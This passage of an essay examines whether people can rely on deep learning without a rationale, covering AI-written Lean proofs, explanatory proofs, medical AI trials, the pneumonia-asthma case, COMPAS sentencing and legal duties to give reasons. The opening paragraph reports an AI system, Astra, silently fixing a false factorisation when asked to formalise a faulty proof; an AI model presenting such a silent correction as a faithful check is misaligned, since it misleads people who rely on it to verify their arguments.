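They also show how easily this happens. They gave Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the proof, but anyone who took this as a check on the original argument would believe a false factorisation.

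Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Even Hansen, a critic, thinks that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. But people read the paper, which the computer hasn't checked, to learn why the theorem is true.

The three also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in all cases. This applies to translation in general, so mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with its code, though a long paper may take them months.

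### Proofs that don't explain

A person can know, on excellent grounds, that a theorem is true and have no idea why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border match. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered one with as few countries as possible. They showed that such a map must contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For every arrangement, a computer confirmed that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn that into a four-colouring of the original. So the original map didn't need a fifth colour, which contradicts the assumption that it did.

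Nobody could check all these cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians were accepting the theorem partly on the evidence of a computer experiment, which was new in mathematics. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof of the theorem, checked in a system similar to Lean. That answered most doubts about whether the theorem is true, but it didn't make the proof more enlightening, since the proof still shows that four colours are enough by, in effect, checking hundreds of separate cases.

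Philosophers disagree about what makes a proof explanatory. A much-discussed example is the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2. One proof is by induction. The formula is right for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding the next number gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

which is the formula for n + 1, so it holds for every n. Another proof writes the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Every column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

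Lean accepts either proof, but most people feel that only the one with the columns explains the formula. Marc Lange has argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove. If they did, the cases n = 1 and n = 5 would help to explain each other, because one could also start from n = 5 and work both up and down. Others reply that a proof may explain a theorem to one reader but not another, depending on what they already know.

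Hills's account of understanding suggests a more practical way to compare proofs, by what a reader can do with them afterwards. Someone who has grasped the columns can work out the sum of 3, 7, 11 and so on without being told the answer, while someone who has followed the induction needs to guess the new formula before starting. AlphaProof's training did not reward this kind of usefulness. It deducted one point for each tactic, which favours short proofs whether or not they explain anything.

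In the clearest recent case, from October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The company convened five physicists to assess it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and said in November that they were satisfied. But they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. OpenAI had not published this text at that point, so other mathematicians could not try to understand it.

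Many of the October manuscripts have the same weakness. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a colleague who found a manuscript on one of his favourite problems and couldn't make sense of it. The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes commercial AI in the field, wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science "that centres human understanding", according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

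Machine proofs don't have to be obscure, though. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to that problem before. Within days, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems, which they could hardly have done without understanding much of the idea.

### How far the exception reaches

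Outside mathematics, people mainly use formal proof to verify computer programs and chips. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, technology companies hope to sell guarantees that the software in an aircraft or a power station will behave as specified. Here too, a proof shows only that the software meets its specification. Proving that landing gear software always follows its rules does not help if the rules are wrong for a wet runway.

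Most questions people ask networks have no formal checker, because the answers don't follow from axioms. Someone might prove that SleepFM's estimate of a patient's risk never falls when a certain input rises, since that is a fact about a mathematical function. But no proof could establish that the patient will develop Parkinson's disease, and doctors need evidence about patients for that.

A checked proof does best on the fifth test, because a formal proof of a statement that experts have read is about the strongest reason to think a claim correct. It also meets the mathematical version of the third test, because its support comes from the axioms and not from examples. For the fourth test, the theorem's assumptions specify where it holds, and people can find which ones the proof needs by removing them. If the author deletes the assumption that b is even, Lean reports an error at the line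 that uses it. Proofs vary in whether people can follow them and whether they explain the result. The six-line proof about even numbers passes both of these tests, but the Yang–Mills proof doesn't fully pass either for the physicists on OpenAI's committee.

Gillies wrote only that networks mostly fail to provide a rationale, so he could accept these proofs as an exception, but his reason still needs restating. He argued from the fact that people can't follow the network, which is an obstacle only when they have nothing else to support its answer. If the network also produces grounds that they can follow and check, they can have a rationale however opaque the network is. A defender of Gillies might answer that the rationale then comes from the axioms and the checker, not from deep learning. That is true of the theorem's validity, but the argument also had to be found, and no person had found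 one for the open problems.

The Yang–Mills committee is harder to place in Gillies's scheme. Its members know that a theorem is true, which isn't a skill, and their reason for believing it is much better than a good track record. But they can't state the grounds or explain the result, so they don't have knowledge with a rationale either. Gillies's distinction needs a further category for results that people have verified but don't yet understand.

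## Deciding whether a use requires a rationale

The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee could take their time, and their incomplete understanding of the proof harmed nobody. A doctor or a judge often has to act the same day, without a proof. In the conclusion of *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies suggests that the distinction between knowledge how and knowledge with a rationale can help people judge whether a particular use of deep learning is suitable. He accepts using it for translation and objects to using it to choose whom to hire, but he doesn't give a procedure for the cases in between.

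His examples, and the debate about AI in medicine, suggest four questions to ask about a use:

1. Can someone notice the network's errors and correct them before they do harm?
2. Does anyone have a right to contest the decision?
3. Will the conditions in which people use the network change?
4. Will people act on the output to change what happens, or do they only want a prediction?

The answers help show which parts of a rationale a use needs. If someone may contest a decision, whoever made it needs grounds that other people can check. If conditions will change, users need to know where the result fails. Users who want to change an outcome need to know something about its causes. Where errors are easy to correct, users may need none of this.

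A tourist who uses a neural network to translate a menu loses little if the translation is wrong. A hospital that uses the same network to translate instructions for taking a medicine risks more, because a patient may take the wrong dose before anyone notices the error. The hospital needs a bilingual nurse to compare the two texts, but it still doesn't need to know why the network chose a particular word. If someone later questions the translation, the original text provides the grounds for settling the dispute.

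### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Diagnosis is harder, because a missed disease may go unnoticed for years. The philosopher Alex London nevertheless argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't reject an accurate diagnostic network just because nobody can explain its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London thinks this is normal in medicine, where the evidence that a treatment works is often much better than the evidence for any theory of how it works.

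Some of those theories have done harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the chest muscles as well as the breast, because they believed taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

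These are good reasons not to trust a rationale just because it is plausible. They are weaker reasons to trust a network, since randomised trials exposed the mistakes and most medical networks have only been tested on past records. London allows for this by proposing that regulators restrict each system to the tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. He also wants trials that compare the system with ordinary care, followed by regular checks. If a network passes, he thinks preferring a simpler, less accurate model puts patients at risk for no good reason.

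Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, mention two differences between a network and aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. How an algorithm works also depends on people, whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature. A hospital that accepts an opaque algorithm may therefore be giving up an understandable one that somebody could have built.

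### Reliability as a reason for belief

Juan Durán and his co-authors have developed a more general defence of relying on results, called computational reliabilism. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can trust the results of computer simulations if the simulations are reliable processes. This view adapts an older philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

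They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, vary the model's assumptions to see whether the results hold, look at how well similar methods have done, and ask experts.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. They imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though they can't follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that a second program to explain the first would be enough, because people would also need a reason to believe that one, and it may be just as opaque. This is a fair objection to many heat maps. But people can test some explanations by experiment, as Nanda's team did when they removed parts of the network that added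 numbers.

A high score isn't enough for reliability on this view. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of its classifications were right, but the figure is a ranking score like SleepFM's, so it measures how often the network ranks pairs of people correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't an accident of fitting.

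Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing someone to be a criminal on the basis of a face. He is surely right, but the reason seems to come from knowledge of the subject. Nobody has a credible account of how the curve of a person's mouth could be connected to crime. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples appeared to be smiling slightly, which is a more likely explanation of the score. So computational reliabilism requires at least a rough idea of why a method should work before a high score can count as evidence of reliability. This makes it closer to Gillies's position than it first appears, although it requires much less than a full rationale.

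Durán and Jongsma also say that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a reliable algorithm warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Two doctors may both accept the forecast and want to be safe, but disagree about which risk is worse. One gives antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

If the algorithm recommends a treatment instead of estimating a risk, it can hide this disagreement. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient whose doctor consults an opaque algorithm that recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may rest on the assumption that she would accept a lot of pain for a few more months of life, and neither she nor her doctor can find out whether it does. A hospital can avoid part of this problem by using systems that estimate risks and leaving the treatment decision to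 the patient.

### What a trial of a diagnostic system establishes

The MASAI trial in Sweden is one of the largest trials of the kind London wants. Kristina Lång and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to one of two procedures. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other, a deep learning program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

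Screening found cancer in 338 of about 53,000 women in the AI group and in 262 of about 53,000 in the other. False alarms were about equally common (1.5% and 1.4%), and the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. But some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, so the main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find between one screening and the next. According to the final results, published in January 2026, there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The share of cancers that screening caught was therefore

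338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80% with AI, and 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 74% without it.

The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance. The statistical range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the old one, and they succeeded.

Because women were assigned to procedures at random, the trial supports the causal claim that using the program in this way led these clinics to find more cancers with less work. The procedure included radiologists, so the trial doesn't show that the program would do as well without them. It also doesn't show that the program would do as well on different equipment in another country, or that fewer women will die. Nor does it explain why a particular mammogram got a high score.

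A woman whom the radiologists call back usually doesn't need that reason, because her diagnosis will rest on more images and perhaps a biopsy. A woman with a low score gets no further tests, so she depends on the procedure's record. This is why the count of interval cancers matters so much. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, supports a similar distinction. It finds a strong case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

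### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project in the United States to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program produced rules from what it had learned, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

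The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. People retelling the story often say that the researchers found the rule in a neural network, but the researchers only assumed that the networks had learned it from the same data.

The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

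To see how dangerous the pattern was, suppose that 8% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, that 25% would die at home, and that 11% of other patients die. A model that estimates the risk for asthmatics at 8% is correct about the records, and testing it on more records from the same hospitals will confirm this. If a hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, 17 more of every 100 asthmatic patients will die, because the 8% estimate holds only for those who get intensive care.

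London draws a different lesson. He says the model correctly estimates the risk of death given the usual care, and that doctors could use it to find patients who need more than that. He thinks it would be a mistake to use the model for the risk without the usual care, which can't be estimated from the data. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. He considers the same sort of model suitable for a health insurer, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

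This seems right, but somebody has to notice which question a model answers. The researchers noticed because they could read the rule, but they missed other patterns that the rule-based program had produced no rules about. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that a history of chest pain or heart disease also went with a lower risk in the data, which the researchers learned only from a later model that people could read. A randomised trial might have revealed the problem too, but only after some of the patients sent home had died.

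Conditions can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Véliz and colleagues imagine a postal district with a toxic factory. An algorithm learns to treat doubtful scans from that district as serious cancer, and it is right to do so until the factory closes. After that, some patients will have operations they don't need. The hospital may not notice, because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks the same as one whose cancer was treated successfully.

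A doctor who knew the factory was the reason would know when to stop relying on the pattern. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to keep testing the algorithm. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal this kind of overtreatment, and few hospitals could run one every year.

### Hiring and sentencing

Gillies considers a hiring system that would learn from a company's past job applications, with the successful candidates marked. The data would show whom managers chose, not who would have done the job well, so a perfect score would mean only that the network had copied the managers' choices, including any prejudice. Gillies objects that if a rejected candidate sues for discrimination, the employer has to give a rationale, which such a network can't supply. He adds that without a rationale, the bias may go unnoticed.

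Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental recruiting program. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers corrected the program for that word, but they couldn't be sure that it had no other way of discriminating, and Amazon abandoned the project. The pneumonia researchers had given up on their networks for almost the same reason.

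An employer also can't easily learn from its errors, since it never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. Similarly, if a judge imprisons someone because a program predicts another crime, nobody will know whether that person would have committed one.

Sentencing is the clearest case for requiring a rationale. A defendant can appeal, the harm is severe, and the sentence is meant to change what the person does later. Policing also changes over time, so a program that learned from old arrests may be wrong about future ones. Some American courts nevertheless use risk scores. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a formula he wasn't allowed to see.

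The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in 2016. It also ruled that a score must not determine a sentence, and that the judge has to explain other factors that support the sentence independently. In principle this gives the defendant a rationale that doesn't depend on the program, but a high score may still influence how severely a judge views those other factors. Véliz and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how reliable such systems are, and Durán and Jongsma cite studies in which COMPAS had a bad influence on judges' decisions.

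### Legal duties to give reasons

Of the laws that require reasons, some require a justification of the decision, others an explanation of the system, and a few require some of both.

Judges have a duty to justify their decisions. In England, section 52 of the Sentencing Act 2020 requires the court to state its reasons for a sentence in open court and in ordinary language. In American federal courts, section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code requires the judge to state the reasons for the particular sentence. Neither law requires the judge to describe the thought process that led to the sentence.

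American credit law is closer to requiring an explanation of the system. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not allow the lender to say only that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one.

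If Lucie's bank were American and her taste in French films had been a main reason for the refusal, the bank would therefore have to tell her so. The law requires a faithful explanation but not a rationale, so the bank wouldn't have to explain what films have to do with repaying a mortgage. The commentary gives the age of an applicant's car as an example of a reason that the lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see its relevance.

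A lender that adds up points for each factor can do this easily. One method the commentary suggests is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. A network doesn't give separate points to each factor, so a lender using one has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as Shapley values, and the answer will depend on the method.

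The leading case in the European Union is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court had to work out what the agency had to tell her.

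That court's expert said she should receive the formula, the data about her, and the value the agency had assigned to each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of scores the agency had calculated in the same way over a year, so she could check whether the explanation was true. The list is a sensible precaution, because an explanation that nobody can check may be unfaithful.

The Court of Justice requires the agency to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that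 information to a court or regulator, which decides how much of it she may see.

So this duty also requires a faithful explanation of the system, and its purpose is to let people challenge the decision. It can apply even if an agency calculates the score and a different company refuses the contract. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court held in 2023 that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

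Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes a little further. It covers decisions with serious effects that rely on high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit and the courts. The person affected can ask for an explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Those elements could include grounds for the decision, though the article doesn't require the grounds to be good.

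It is less clear when people can use this right. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

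California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover dismissals. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply. If a larger company dismisses a worker mainly on the basis of an automated system, she will be able to ask how the system used her data and how the company used the output. As in the European case, the company must explain the system, but it could do so in full and still have had a poor reason to dismiss her.

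### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Durán and Jongsma reply that this might defeat the purpose of using AI. Whether it does depends largely on how much less accurate the readable models are.

Caruana and colleagues measured this on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

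g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant and g converts a probability to a scale on which scores can be added. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map for two features together. The age score is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those over 85. On the usual scale, this difference of 0.6 raises a 10% risk of death to about 17%.

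They compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a larger set of records, where the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The scores use the same ranking measure as SleepFM's.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Readable model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
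| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model was as good as the opaque ones on both tasks. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, so they did about as well as the readable model. But on another set of pneumonia records from that project, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so anyone who insisted on a readable model at that time would have given up a lot of accuracy.

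The evidence about COMPAS is similar. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS, which Durán and Jongsma call highly accurate, was right about 65% of the time for defendants in one Florida county. A formula that used only a person's age and number of earlier convictions was right about 67% of the time. Rudin and her colleagues matched COMPAS's accuracy, approximately, with three rules, which predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

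Anyone can apply these rules by hand and see what is wrong with them. A 19-year-old man with no record could object that the rules count his age and sex against him rather than anything he has done. He couldn't make that objection to a secret score. But the rules don't give the judge a rationale for a longer sentence, since they only identify groups that the police have tended to arrest again.

Hospital and criminal records consist of items that already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure, but a photograph consists of pixels, and nobody has found a short list of rules about pixels that recognises a tumour. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they compared it with. In 2021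 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image parts which such a network treats as similar can look quite different to people. For translation, nobody has built a readable model that comes close to a deep network.

When a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, there is little reason to choose the opaque one for a decision that people can contest. Users still have to remember that the readable model's curves show associations. The curve for asthma in Caruana's model again showed a lower risk, but doctors knew this was misleading because they knew about intensive care, and they could redraw the curve by hand. Redrawing is useful if the doctors are right, but surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy might have wrongly altered a model that correctly showed no benefit from the larger operation.
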